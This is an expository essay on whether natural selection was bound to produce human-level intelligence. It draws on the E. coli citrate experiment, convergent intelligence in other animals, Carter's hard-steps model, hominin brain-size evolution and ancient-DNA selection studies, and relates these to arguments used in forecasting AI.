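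In *Replaying evolution* (2017), Blount reports testing more than 40 trillion cells over almost three years. Citrate-eaters evolved again 17 times, always from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), he reports finding none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Those early cells were about two-fifths of the total, so they should have produced about seven of the 17 if the change had been equally likely throughout.

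The population's history explains the difference. As its bacteria ate glucose, they released acetate, the acid in vinegar, and some of their descendants evolved to feed on it. The mutations that helped them use acetate also happened to make their metabolism better suited to citrate. Then the duplication of a stretch of DNA switched on a gene for importing citrate that is normally off when oxygen is present. This helped only a little at first, but selection quickly improved it.

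Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found another reason for the delay. Eating citrate would have helped the ancestor slightly, but bacteria rapidly getting better at using glucose would have crowded out any citrate-eater. Some of those improvements then made eating citrate harmful. It became useful again only after the acetate mutations. By then, competition had eased enough for weak citrate-eaters to survive and improve.

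Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that the evolution of citrate-eating in Lenski's *E. coli* experiment was contingent. When they gave a different strain nothing but citrate to eat, citrate-eaters appeared within 12 to 100 generations. Lenski's strain has a broken gene, so it needs an extra mutation to use citrate fully. Minnich and Hovde put the odds of acquiring both mutations at about one in 100 trillion, and roughly 100 trillion cells had lived in the experiment by the time citrate-eaters appeared.

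Their results show that eating citrate is not hard for *E. coli* in general, but they don't explain why Blount's later bacteria evolved the ability again and the earlier ones did not. They also attribute the long wait partly to a broken gene that the strain had inherited, which is a kind of dependence on history.

Conway Morris accepts that the citrate result was contingent but calls it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can already eat citrate. In the wild, even *E. coli* sometimes gains this ability by picking up loops of DNA from other bacteria. His reply is fair if the question is whether anything will evolve to eat citrate, but not if it is whether this particular population will. Likewise, even if apes were unlikely to evolve human-level intelligence, some other lineage might have.

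Other experiments suggest that selection often erases the effects of history on performance but not on genes. In one of the 51 laboratory studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, researchers took bacteria from all twelve of Lenski's populations and switched their sugar from glucose to maltose. The populations differed greatly in fitness at first but were nearly equal after 1,000 generations.

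In nature, a chance event can still have effects long afterwards. Blount describes how Joseph Thornton's team reconstructed ancient versions of a protein that lets vertebrates respond to the hormone cortisol. Between about 440 and 420 million years ago, five mutations made the protein respond to cortisol alone. When the team put those five into the older version, it stopped responding to any hormone. The five had depended on other mutations that had no effect on hormone sensitivity by themselves, so natural selection could not have favored those earlier mutations for the change they later allowed.

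### Clever animals on other branches

If intelligence is one of the designs that evolution keeps finding, it should have appeared in lineages far from ours. To a considerable extent it has:

| Animals | Last ancestor shared with humans | Example of their abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes | 6 to 7 million years ago for chimpanzees | Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and strip twigs to fish for termites |
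| Whales and dolphins | about 90 million years ago | Some Australian dolphins wear sponges on their snouts to search the seabed, a habit that calves learn from their mothers |
| Crows and their relatives | about 320 million years ago | New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs |
| Parrots | about 320 million years ago | Alex, a grey parrot trained by the psychologist Irene Pepperberg, could name colours and shapes and count up to six objects |
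| Octopuses | more than 550 million years ago | Veined octopuses carry halves of coconut shells and assemble them into a shelter |

Octopuses are the strongest evidence of convergence. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) notes that their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny, unintelligent marine worm. Apes are the weakest evidence, because much of their cleverness probably comes from an ancestor they share with us. Birds, whales and octopuses evolved capable brains separately, so reaching roughly their level of intelligence cannot be very unlikely for animals that already have nerve cells.

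None of these animals evolved a language that combines words to express any number of new thoughts. None has shown more than traces of cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and skills that build up over generations as animals learn from one another. As a result, none of them controls fire, farms or does science. Some have handicaps. Dolphins have no hands and could not light a fire under water, and most octopuses live only a year or two and never meet their parents. But crows and parrots live on land, can handle objects and learn from one another. Dolphins and their relatives have also had large brains for about 15 million years, much longer than hominins have.

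Mills and colleagues see human intelligence mostly as a higher degree of abilities that other animals have, such as using tools, solving problems and following another's gaze. They suggest that it may even have evolved more than once among hominins, with our species then driving the others to extinction. On their view, our species may have no rival today only because it took over the whole niche.

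That could explain why no second species has caught up since, but not why none got there before us. Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?* asks why no octopus, dolphin, dinosaur or other ape crossed the gap earlier, when all had millions of years to do it. It also reports a later talk in which Conway Morris argued that animals will never match human abstract thought. This seems to conflict with his earlier claim that evolution was bound to produce something like a human. If the gap is that wide, the convergences he collected do not include the most important step, the one to human-level intelligence.

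### Carter's argument from timing

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter approached the question by comparing three lengths of time rather than studying animals. The first is the age of the Earth when humans appeared, almost 5 billion years. The second is the Sun's stable life, about 10 billion years. The third, which is unknown, is the average time evolution would take to produce intelligent observers on a planet that stayed habitable indefinitely.

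Carter argued that if the average time observers take to evolve on a suitable planet were much shorter than the Sun's life, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a coincidence if the two were about equal, because how long stars burn has nothing to do with how fast life evolves. He concluded that the average is probably much longer than the Sun's life, so most suitable planets never produce observers.

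The fact that humans exist is much weaker evidence than it seems that human-level intelligence was likely to evolve, because observers can only find themselves where observers have evolved. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Suppose a puzzle takes 100 hours on average, and an interviewer speaks only to people who solved it within an hour. Their times would be spread across the hour and average about 30 minutes. The interviews would not reveal that 99 people in 100 had failed to solve it within the hour.

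People who look back at their own ancestry will always find that every necessary step succeeded, however unlikely it was. Our ancestry is therefore weak evidence that the steps were likely, provided there are enough planets for the whole sequence to succeed somewhere. Clever animals on other branches are better evidence, because humans could have evolved whether or not octopuses became intelligent. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom use this point in estimating how hard AI is to build. But this evidence covers only what happened after the lineages split. Humans and octopuses share the origin of life and of complex cells, so octopuses can't show that those steps were easy.

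Carter proposed that human evolution had to pass through one or more "hard steps", transitions that were needed for humans and unlikely to happen in the time available. Suppose that a step has a small constant chance λ of happening in each billion years. Its chance of having happened by time t is then about λt. With two steps in sequence, if the first happens at time s, the second has only t − s left. Adding up the possibilities for every s gives λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is about

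P = λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

Among planets that complete all n steps within their habitable lifetime T, the share that have finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. The rates cancel out, so how unlikely each step was doesn't affect when these planets finish. On average, they finish at nT/(n + 1).

In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) takes T, the time available, to be about 5.7 billion years, because the Sun will slowly make the Earth uninhabitable well before it burns out. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through that period. This best matches four hard steps, which would on average be finished four-fifths of the way through. With Carter's T of 10 billion years, the best match is a single step.

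The match is loose, however, as the formula shows when T is 5.7 billion years:

| Hard steps | Average finish (billions of years) | Chance of finishing in the last fifth of T | Likelihood of finishing when humans did, relative to one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 36% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 59% | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 74% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 89% | 1.3 |

Four steps fit the date of human origins only twice as well as one step, and six fit about as well as four. We also can't infer from the date how rare humans are. If each of four steps took ten times the habitable lifetime on average, about one planet in 250,000 would complete them. If each took a hundred times the habitable lifetime, about one in 2.4 billion would. The successful planets would finish at the same times in both cases.

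### Were there any hard steps?

Carter expected hard steps because he could not think of anything that would have greatly delayed humans if evolution tends to produce them quickly. Mills and colleagues reply that the Earth itself caused the delay. For about the first half of the Earth's history, the atmosphere had almost no oxygen, which complex cells and animals need. The highest settlements today suggest that people need at least 53% to 59% of the present oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The air reliably reached that level only 420 to 400 million years ago, after 91% of the Earth's history. Open fires probably need about 88% of the present level.

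They then question the evidence that particular steps were unlikely. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*, each of which seems to have happened only once. But a trait that evolved several times can look as if it evolved only once if all but one of the lineages that had it died out. The first lineage to evolve it may also have taken up the space that others needed, or changed the world so that it could not evolve again. Early life, for example, eventually added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

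Evidence that an evolutionary step happened more than once could easily vanish. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. They then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know about them.

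Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. Their alternative also works only if the changes to the Earth were themselves likely. They argue that once photosynthesis was releasing oxygen, a rise in oxygen was only a matter of time, but they accept that if the rise was unlikely, it would be a geological hard step.

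Watson keeps the model but accepts much of the point about delays. He estimates that it took about half a billion years for photosynthesis to change the atmosphere, and more than a billion for complex cells to transform the planet. If the next step cannot happen during these periods, and their total length is Δ, the last step comes on average at

(nT + Δ) / (n + 1)

If T is 5.7 billion years and Δ is 1.5 billion, the last step happens on average at 4.3 billion years with two steps and at 4.65 billion with three. Humans appeared at about 4.56 billion years, so the best fit is between two and three steps rather than four. Watson suggests that the steps were oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and, last, the emergence of humans.

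Watson calls this a toy model and admits there is no obvious reason to divide evolution into a few hard steps and many easy ones. He does not claim that life was unlikely to begin, and he accepts that the alternative, in which environmental change sets the pace, is defensible. His estimate of two or three hard steps is the best fit if such steps exist, but the fit does not show that they do.

He also counts the emergence of humans as a hard step by definition. If the route from the first animals to people was instead slow but predictable, and took about half a billion years, then that time is added to Δ and the same formula gives about 2.2 steps. Photosynthesis and complex cells would be enough to account for these, with no hard step between the first animals and people. So we can't tell from the timing whether this last stretch, which matters most to AI forecasters, was hard.

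Watson also thinks human-level intelligence was lucky because he sees nothing that would have stopped a technological species from arising at any time in the last 500 million years, yet only one is known. The oxygen argument shortens that period to about 400 million years, which is still a long time. Mills and colleagues add that the remains of an industrial civilisation from the distant past might be missing or hard to recognise, but nobody has found evidence of one. Intelligence may still have risen slowly and predictably, since primate brains were growing for more than 55 million years. On present evidence, the last stretch looks more like luck than any other part of human evolution, though a single success is weak evidence of how often it would happen.

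Observing planets around other stars could test whether the early steps were hard. Watson predicts that astronomers will almost certainly not find one where life has made the atmosphere rich in oxygen, while Mills and colleagues expect such planets to be common if they are old enough. Finding one would suggest that photosynthesis was not a hard step, but only signs of alien technology would bear directly on the last step.

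### Likelihood and direction

Selection need not have favoured intelligence even if most Earth-like planets eventually produced intelligent species, and it could have favoured intelligence even if the chance of producing such a species was tiny.

The citrate-eating bacteria show how luck and direction can combine. For thousands of generations, selection improved their use of glucose and acetate and, as a by-product, made them more likely to evolve the ability to use citrate. A rare mutation then produced that ability, and selection strongly favoured it. Someone who saw only the ancestor and the final population might think the bacteria had been evolving toward citrate all along.

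It is easy to make the same mistake about human ancestry, which is also subject to an observation selection effect. Anyone able to ask about the history of intelligence must descend from a lineage that reached it, so that lineage will look like a path toward intelligence whatever selection favoured along the way. Whether selection favoured intelligence in hominins for most of the time since the split from chimpanzees, or only late in that period, depends on what larger brains did for the individuals who had them.

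## Was the human brain enlarged because intelligence was selected for?

Brains rot, but researchers can tell how big a brain was from the space inside the skull, which they measure in cubic centimetres. They can't measure intelligence directly from fossils. To show that selection favoured intelligence in hominins, a biologist has to show that larger brains helped individuals leave more offspring, and that the larger brains did this by making them cleverer.

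### What the skulls show

The volumes in this table come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025).

| Hominins | When they lived | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest hominins | about 7 million years ago | about 350 cm³ |
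| *Homo habilis* | about 2 million years ago | 500 to 800 cm³ |
| Asian *Homo erectus* | about 1.5 million to 100,000 years ago | around 1,000 cm³ |
| Early Neanderthals from Sima de los Huesos, Spain | about 400,000 years ago | 1,241 cm³ on average |
| *Homo naledi*, South Africa | about 300,000 years ago | 465 to 610 cm³ |
| *Homo floresiensis*, Indonesia | about 100,000 to 50,000 years ago | about 430 cm³ |
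| Late Neanderthals | less than 100,000 years ago | 1,600 to 1,700 cm³ in several skulls |
| Late Palaeolithic *Homo sapiens* | about 50,000 to 12,000 years ago | 1,499 cm³ on average |

Hominin brain volume rose about fourfold in seven million years, but not in every lineage. *Homo floresiensis* stood about a metre tall, and *Homo naledi* lived at the same time as Neanderthals. Both had brains closer in size to a chimpanzee's than to ours. Palaeoanthropologists dispute whether their ancestors lost large brains or never had them. Either way, larger brains were not favoured everywhere. Some hominins survived with small brains until very recently, and *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools.

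Brains have also shrunk in our own species. The average has fallen by roughly a tenth, from 1,499 cm³ to about 1,350 cm³, though the exact drop depends on which skulls one compares. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles place the decrease within the last 10,000 years, when people were taking up farming and building cities.

Researchers have long argued about whether the earlier growth was gradual or came in jumps. Gould and Niles Eldredge thought that each hominin species changed little while it existed, and that average brain size rose because larger-brained species did better than others. *Through Time and Across Traits* points out that such a trend has a different cause from change within species. If Gould and Eldredge were right, the long rise would mostly reflect which species survived, and selection need not have steadily enlarged brains within any of them.

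*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 285 skulls. The team split each skull's age into two numbers, the average age of its species and how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. If brains had grown only when new species appeared, the second number would not help predict a skull's volume. It did help, because later skulls were larger than earlier ones within species. After allowing for this and for body mass, the team found no further trend over time between species. The result held across 1,000 runs with different family trees, dates and species labels, and when they checked whether *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* differed from the rest.

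Brains grew faster in later species. *Australopithecus africanus* changed little, *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens* changed more, and Neanderthals changed fastest. Püschel and colleagues conclude that the strength of selection for larger brains varied between species and periods. This counts against Yudkowsky's premise of steady selection, though faster growth, here or on the human branch of the mammal tree, need not mean stronger selection.

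Body mass is unknown for 184 of the 285 skulls, so the team drew plausible values from other members of the same species. The sample also has far fewer species than skulls, so the analysis could have missed a modest jump in brain size at the start of a new species. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* still emphasizes that brain size often stayed the same for long periods, both within single regions and across Africa, Europe and Asia.

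Drift is the least likely explanation of the overall pattern. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compared four models of how brain size relative to body size changed across hominin species. The best model combined a trend toward larger brains with acceleration. On the usual statistical measure, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, its advantage is equivalent to odds of about 80 to 1 over a random walk, but only about 2 to 1 over acceleration without an upward trend. So across species, the evidence that change sped up is stronger than the evidence that it had a direction. The upward trend is clearer within species.

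### Why larger brains might have paid

Brain tissue uses so much energy that most researchers look for a large benefit to explain why the human brain grew. According to ecological accounts, the benefit was food. Fruit ripens at different times in scattered places, nuts and roots may require tools, and prey runs away, so an animal that remembers and plans should eat better. A changeable climate would make these abilities more useful.

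Social accounts emphasise dealing with others of the same species. An animal in a large group has to keep track of allies and rivals, and since rivals can evolve greater intelligence too, this could lead to an arms race. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar popularised this idea as the social brain hypothesis. Cultural accounts instead emphasise learning from others. An individual that can copy how others make a spear or cook a root avoids years of trial and error, and a larger brain is more useful when there is more to copy.

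Researchers usually test these ideas by comparing living species. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found that brain size in primates consistently correlated with ecology, particularly diet, and they found some support for sociality. In carnivores, the best predictor was home range size. For culture, Simon Reader and Kevin Laland reported in 2002 that primates with larger brains for their bodies were more often seen innovating and learning from one another.

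The answer can depend on which part of the brain one measures. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* tested whether 11 variables predict the size of the whole brain and of two regions at the front of it that help with planning and control. The distance an animal travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicted all three sizes. Population density, a rough measure of how demanding social life is, predicted the size of one of the two regions as strongly as distance did. It was a much weaker predictor of whole-brain size and had no detectable relationship with the size of the other region.

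Results also differ between analyses. Alex DeCasien and colleagues found in 2017 that diet predicted primate brain size but sociality did not. In 2023 Mark Grabowski and colleagues found that both did.

The correlations could not show what selection favoured, even if everyone agreed on them. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain that if species with larger groups have larger brains, group life may have enlarged the brains, or the brains may have grown for another reason and then made larger groups possible. A third factor could also have changed both. For instance, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) found that temperature was a major predictor of body size in our genus over the last million years, in *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*. Brain size rises with body size across species, so a cold climate could have enlarged brains by enlarging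 bodies, without making intelligence more useful.

Human brain size is also hard to explain by statistical comparison, which needs many cases, because brains tripled in size in only one lineage. A rule that holds across 100 primate species may not explain the species that departs furthest from it.

### A simulated hominin

Mauricio González-Forero, a theoretical biologist, simulated human evolution with a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms, so we can check its predictions against fossils. Its best-known result is that human brains grew as a by-product of selection on the ovaries. What this result means depends on how the parts of the model fit together, which González-Forero (2024) describes in detail in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*.

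Every individual in the model is a female who reproduces by cloning herself. Her body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and somatic tissue, which is everything else. Her energy budget is her resting metabolic rate, which rises with body size. She uses part of it to maintain the tissue she has and the rest to grow more. A kilogram of brain takes 313 megajoules a year to maintain, and a kilogram of somatic tissue takes 30. For a 50 kg woman with a 1.3 kg brain, that comes to about 410 megajoules for the brain and 1,460 for the rest, so the brain uses a little over a fifth, close to its real share.

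Her genes determine how she divides her growth energy among the three tissues at each age. A gene that sends more to the brain in childhood leaves less for the body and reproduction at that age. Only these divisions mutate in the model, and brain size results from them.

Half of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills. The model measures skill in terabytes, with memory costing 50 megajoules per terabyte per year. Once an adult has stopped learning, all of this energy goes into memory, so

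adult skill = (0.5 × 313 × brain mass) / 50

In the model, a brain of 0.6 kg can therefore hold about 1.9 terabytes of skill, and one of 1.3 kg about 4.1 terabytes. An adult with twice the brain mass has twice the skill, because skill in the model depends only on brain mass.

In the model, an individual uses her skills to get energy through a mix of four challenges: getting food alone, getting it with a partner, competing for it against another individual, and competing for it alongside a partner against another pair. More skill brings in more energy, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. When returns diminish strongly, more learning soon becomes almost useless, but when they diminish weakly, it continues to help. González-Forero suggests that cumulative culture could produce weakly diminishing returns, because skilled people would always have more to learn from others, but the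 model doesn't simulate culture.

The last piece is fitness. Fertility is proportional to the mass of the follicles in the ovaries that are about to release eggs. The chance of surviving from one age to the next, p, is the same for everyone at every age. If F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on are a female's follicle mass at successive ages, her expected number of offspring is proportional to

F₁ + pF₂ + p²F₃ + …

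Brain size, body size and skill do not appear in this sum.

### How the brain grows without selection on it

A mutation that sends more of a girl's growth energy to her brain leaves less for her follicles while she is young. As an adult she has more skill, so she collects more energy and can support more follicles than her neighbours. Across many such mutations, large brains become associated with low fertility early in life and high fertility later.

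González-Forero's equation for the change in brain size has the same form as Lande's. In simplified notation it is

change in brain size ∝ C₁β₁ + C₂β₂ + C₃β₃ + …

Here Cⱼ is the genetic covariance between brain size and follicle mass at age j, and βⱼ is the strength of selection on follicle mass at that age. There is no term for selection on brain size because that selection is zero. As an example with invented numbers for two ages, let C₁ = −0.2 and C₂ = 0.5, and let β₁ = 0.3 and β₂ = 0.2, since selection weakens with age as fewer individuals survive. The sum of the products Cⱼβⱼ is −0.06 + 0.10 = 0.04, so brains evolve to be larger. If every C were zero, brain size would not change.

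This is why González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain a spandrel, a word that Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture. A spandrel is the roughly triangular space beside an arch, which builders get whenever they put an arch against a wall, whether or not they want it. A spandrel can still be useful. Brains in the model are very useful, since they supply the skills that bring in food.

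### How well the model fits

González-Forero started with a simulated australopith and changed only the mix of challenges and the returns to learning. This was enough for adult brains and bodies to evolve to the sizes of six *Homo* species: *habilis*, *ergaster*, *erectus*, *heidelbergensis*, *neanderthalensis* and *sapiens*. The fit was worse for *Australopithecus afarensis*. The best-fitting mix for *Homo sapiens* was 60% getting food alone, 30% getting it with a partner and 10% competition between groups. For Neanderthals it was 80% getting food alone and 20% getting it with a partner.

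In the simulations, brains grew most when individuals faced the environment alone and kept benefiting from learning. Cooperation made brains smaller, because an individual could rely on her partner's skill instead of spending energy on a large brain. Competition started arms races, but these didn't produce stable, human-sized brains once the model included how much energy brains actually use. If that is right, the social brain hypothesis explains less about humans than its popularity suggests.

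The match to adult sizes is a weaker test than it seems, because González-Forero and the biologist Andy Gardner had searched for the mixes that brought adult brain and body size closest to the fossils. The four proportions must add up to 100%, so for each species they could adjust three of them and choose between strong and weak returns, with only two numbers to match. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles know of no data on how hominins divided their effort. The figure of 60% for *Homo sapiens* is therefore what the model needs to produce a human brain, and there is no independent evidence for it.

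Other matches are more informative because they concern patterns that were not fitted species by species. In the model, larger-brained species take longer to reach adult brain size, with *Homo habilis* taking two to three years, *Homo erectus* seven to eight and *Homo sapiens* more than 12. Brain scans of living people show a peak at about 12, although older studies found that 90% or more of the growth happens before seven. The switch to weakly diminishing returns comes between *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, about when stone tools suggest that cumulative culture began. Still, González-Forero had adjusted several other settings by hand until the human growth curves looked roughly right, so the timing of human growth is not a fully independent test.

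The model also clearly fails in places. Before reaching its final size, the simulated *Homo habilis* brain swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g, which no fossils support. The simulated *Homo ergaster* brain also swings up and down. The Neanderthal and *Homo heidelbergensis* brains reach full size within about 1.1 million years of starting from a *habilis*-like ancestor, which is much too early. The model does produce a recent decrease in *Homo sapiens* brain size, but the decrease is only about 20 g and happens about 180,000 years ago instead of within the last 10,000 years.

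Some of these errors come from the way González-Forero set up each run. Each run suddenly placed the australopith's genes in the conditions of a later species, which changed its brain and body size before any evolution had happened. In the *Homo sapiens* run, this immediate response brought adult brain size to about 0.6 kg, and evolution produced the rest of the increase. Real conditions presumably changed more slowly.

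The outcome also depends on the starting point. With a different set of ancestral genes, the conditions that otherwise produce *Homo sapiens* led to animals with no brain at all. Their ancestors' bodies had been too small for a large brain to be an advantage when they faced social challenges as well as ecological ones. When individuals faced only ecological challenges, brains grew even from those genes. The run that produces a human is therefore a good example of contingency, but the model has no males, no sexual recombination and a newborn brain of fixed size, so it can't be used to estimate how much contingency there was in nature.

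### Does "by-product" come from the data or from the definition?

The model assumes that the brain is not under direct selection. González-Forero made fertility depend only on follicles and survival depend on no trait, so only follicles could be under direct selection. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that this is necessarily so and perhaps trivial in hindsight.

A simple case shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that one more unit of brain brings in enough food for two more units of follicles, and that fitness W equals follicle mass. If we hold follicles fixed, as Lande's β requires, and enlarge the brain, fitness doesn't change, so direct selection on the brain is zero (∂W/∂b = 0, where b is brain size). If we enlarge the brain by one unit and let follicles respond, fitness rises by two (dW/db = 2).

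By the same reasoning, almost anything that helps an animal feed itself would be a by-product. A hawk with sharper eyes catches more mice and lays more eggs, but if we count only eggs as fitness, there is no direct selection on its eyesight. Most biologists would still say that selection favoured sharp eyes, because they cause hawks to leave more offspring, which is Sober's test of selection *for* a trait. In González-Forero's model, brains pass that test for much of the run, because a larger brain brings in the energy needed to produce offspring.

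González-Forero calculated this wider effect and calls it total selection. Total selection on brain size was mostly positive when brains were the size of *Homo habilis*'s, but slightly negative by the time they were human-sized. Total selection on skill was positive at every age throughout. So by Sober's definition, the simulated hominins were under selection for skill all along, and for larger brains during at least the early part of the expansion.

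The last part of the growth looks more like a true by-product. Slightly smaller brains would have been better for the simulated humans, but they didn't evolve because the model's genes control how energy is divided and cannot shrink the brain without affecting other tissues. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that this excess size might help explain why human brains have shrunk recently, though the model gets the date of the shrinkage wrong.

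They also cite genetic evidence for a link between brains and fertility. Many genes active in the brain are also active in the testis, and some mutations that affect male reproduction also enlarge the head. This makes shared genes plausible, but organs commonly share genes. The evidence would support the model only if the mutations that enlarge the brain also increased fertility, which a list of genes active in both organs doesn't show.

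González-Forero's assumption that survival is constant matters because larger brains may well improve survival. When Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, the larger-brained females survived better among predators, although the males did not. If González-Forero's model let skill improve survival, there would be direct selection on skill, and brain size would be a by-product of that selection instead. Which trait counts as selected for therefore depends on which one the modeller assumes directly affects fitness.

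An earlier analysis reached the opposite conclusion to González-Forero's. It found that direct selection on brain size must have driven the increase from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo sapiens*, but it assumed that selection on other traits didn't matter. Neither analysis can settle what selection acted on, because each assumed in advance which traits it could act on. González-Forero says the model shows how human brains could have evolved but hasn't established why they did. The next step would be to run many versions of the model, with and without an effect of skill on survival, and see which one fits the fossils best. This is now practical because a run takes about four minutes, compared with about three days for the previous version.

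Leaving aside the word "by-product", the model is relevant to the argument about AI. When its conditions stay fixed, brains grow for a time and then stop. Under the conditions that suit *Australopithecus*, they stay at roughly that size indefinitely. Reaching human size requires changes in how individuals get their food and in how long they keep benefiting from learning. These changes increase the advantage of a larger brain, which is a rise in selection pressure in the ordinary sense. González-Forero chose the conditions to fit the fossils, so the model doesn't prove that pressure rose in real hominins, but it is consistent with Püschel and colleagues' conclusion that the strength of selection varied.

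Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky was that selection had not been favouring what made humans dominant. The model is not enough to support this, because skill in the model was useful from the start and became more useful later. Someone could accept the model and still think that the premise of steady selection is right about the direction of the pressure but wrong about its strength.

### Genes that enlarge the cortex

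Geneticists have found some of the mutations that made larger brains possible. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported that ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans among living species, makes certain cells that produce neurons divide more often. The gene arose about five million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene. A later change to a single letter of its DNA gave it this function. When the team added it to mouse embryos, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, gained more of these cells and sometimes folded, though a mouse's cortex is normally smooth. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues added the gene to marmoset fetuses, which grew a larger and more folded cortex.

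In 2018 two teams reported on another set of human genes, called NOTCH2NL, which arose as partial copies of the gene NOTCH2. They delay the point at which the cells that produce neurons turn into neurons themselves, so the pool of dividing cells grows for longer and makes more neurons in the end. The copies probably became active three to four million years ago, not long before hominin brains began to expand. People missing the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains some of these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have large ones, though the stretch also contains other genes.

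Neanderthals had both ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, so the genes are older than our split from them. Experiments on these genes show that a few mutations can have a large effect on the cortex, which makes it more plausible that brains could triple in a short time. The experiments cannot show why the mutations spread. A larger cortex might have helped the first carriers, or the mutations might have had some other useful effect or spread by chance. A helpful mutation that spreads quickly leaves a recognisable pattern in the DNA around it, but after millions of years that pattern has gone.

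### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA lets researchers track how common variants were over time instead of inferring this from living people. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) compared the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years with that of 6,438 people from recent times. For each of 9.7 million variants, they tested whether its frequency had moved in one direction by more than migration, mixture and chance would explain. They found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, mostly affecting traits such as immunity and metabolism.

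They then looked for selection on traits that many genes influence. A polygenic score adds up the variants a person carries, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people alive today. The polygenic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, and the one for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago. These trends disappeared only after the team left out hundreds of places in the genome, so no single gene was responsible.

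The rise is measured in standard deviations of the score, which accounts for only a small part of the differences between people, so it is not the same as a rise in intelligence. If the score accounted for 5% of the differences in test results, a shift of 0.74 would correspond to about two and a half IQ points, assuming the variants had the same effects in a Neolithic village as in a modern city, which they may not have. Akbari and colleagues point out that nobody in a preliterate society took an intelligence test or went to school, so selection must have favoured some other trait.

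That other trait may have had little to do with thinking. The variants that raise the scores for schooling and intelligence overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, and selection may have favoured them because they lower that risk. Akbari and colleagues split the score for schooling into a cognitive and a non-cognitive part, but both had risen and the team could not tell the two trends apart. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* variants that are now associated with high test scores, but nobody knows whether there was selection *for* intelligence.

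Another worry is that people with different ancestry can differ in both their genes and their schooling for unrelated reasons. Akbari and colleagues repeated the test for schooling with weights from East Asian studies, where such differences should not line up with those in ancient Europe, and found the same trend. Weights from comparisons within families, which avoid the problem, showed a trend in the same direction, but the statistical evidence was weak. The trend is probably real, though its size is less certain.

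The anthropologist John Hawks raises two more problems in *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026). The weights depend on which variants people tend to inherit together, and that pattern was different in ancient populations. The method also assumes that selection on each variant stayed constant over the whole period, so it will miss many cases where selection changed. Hawks thinks the people with the most descendants today were those who made life in growing farming societies work, and that any genes slightly correlated with that choice spread as a side effect.

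*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports a similar trend in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, probably including many of the same people. Their score for general cognition rose over time. A second score covered variants in parts of the genome that changed unusually fast early in human evolution, which the paper links to language, but that score stayed flat over the last 20,000 years. Language ability may already have been in place, with later selection acting on something else.

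Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the score for brain volume. In the one period when researchers can follow selection directly, variants linked to test scores became more common while brains, judging by skulls, got smaller. Brain size is therefore an unreliable guide to which mental abilities selection was favouring, at least over a few thousand years. The way people lived changed unusually during this period, and Akbari and colleagues think that selection pressures may have shifted more then than before. David Reich, who leads the laboratory behind the study, implied in The Debrief's *10000 years of human evolution reveals natural selection is accelerating* that ancient DNA may never reach the period he considers most important in human evolution, between one and two million years ago.

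## Did intelligence or shared culture make humans dominant?

People 300,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but humans stayed rare for most of the time since. According to Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, there were perhaps a few hundred thousand humans 70,000 years ago, roughly the number of wild chimpanzees today. We should expect such a delay if shared knowledge made humans dominant, because knowledge takes time to build up, whereas if the intelligence of individuals did, something must have delayed its effects. For evolution to have been aiming at human dominance, even loosely, it would have had to favour whichever of the two was responsible.

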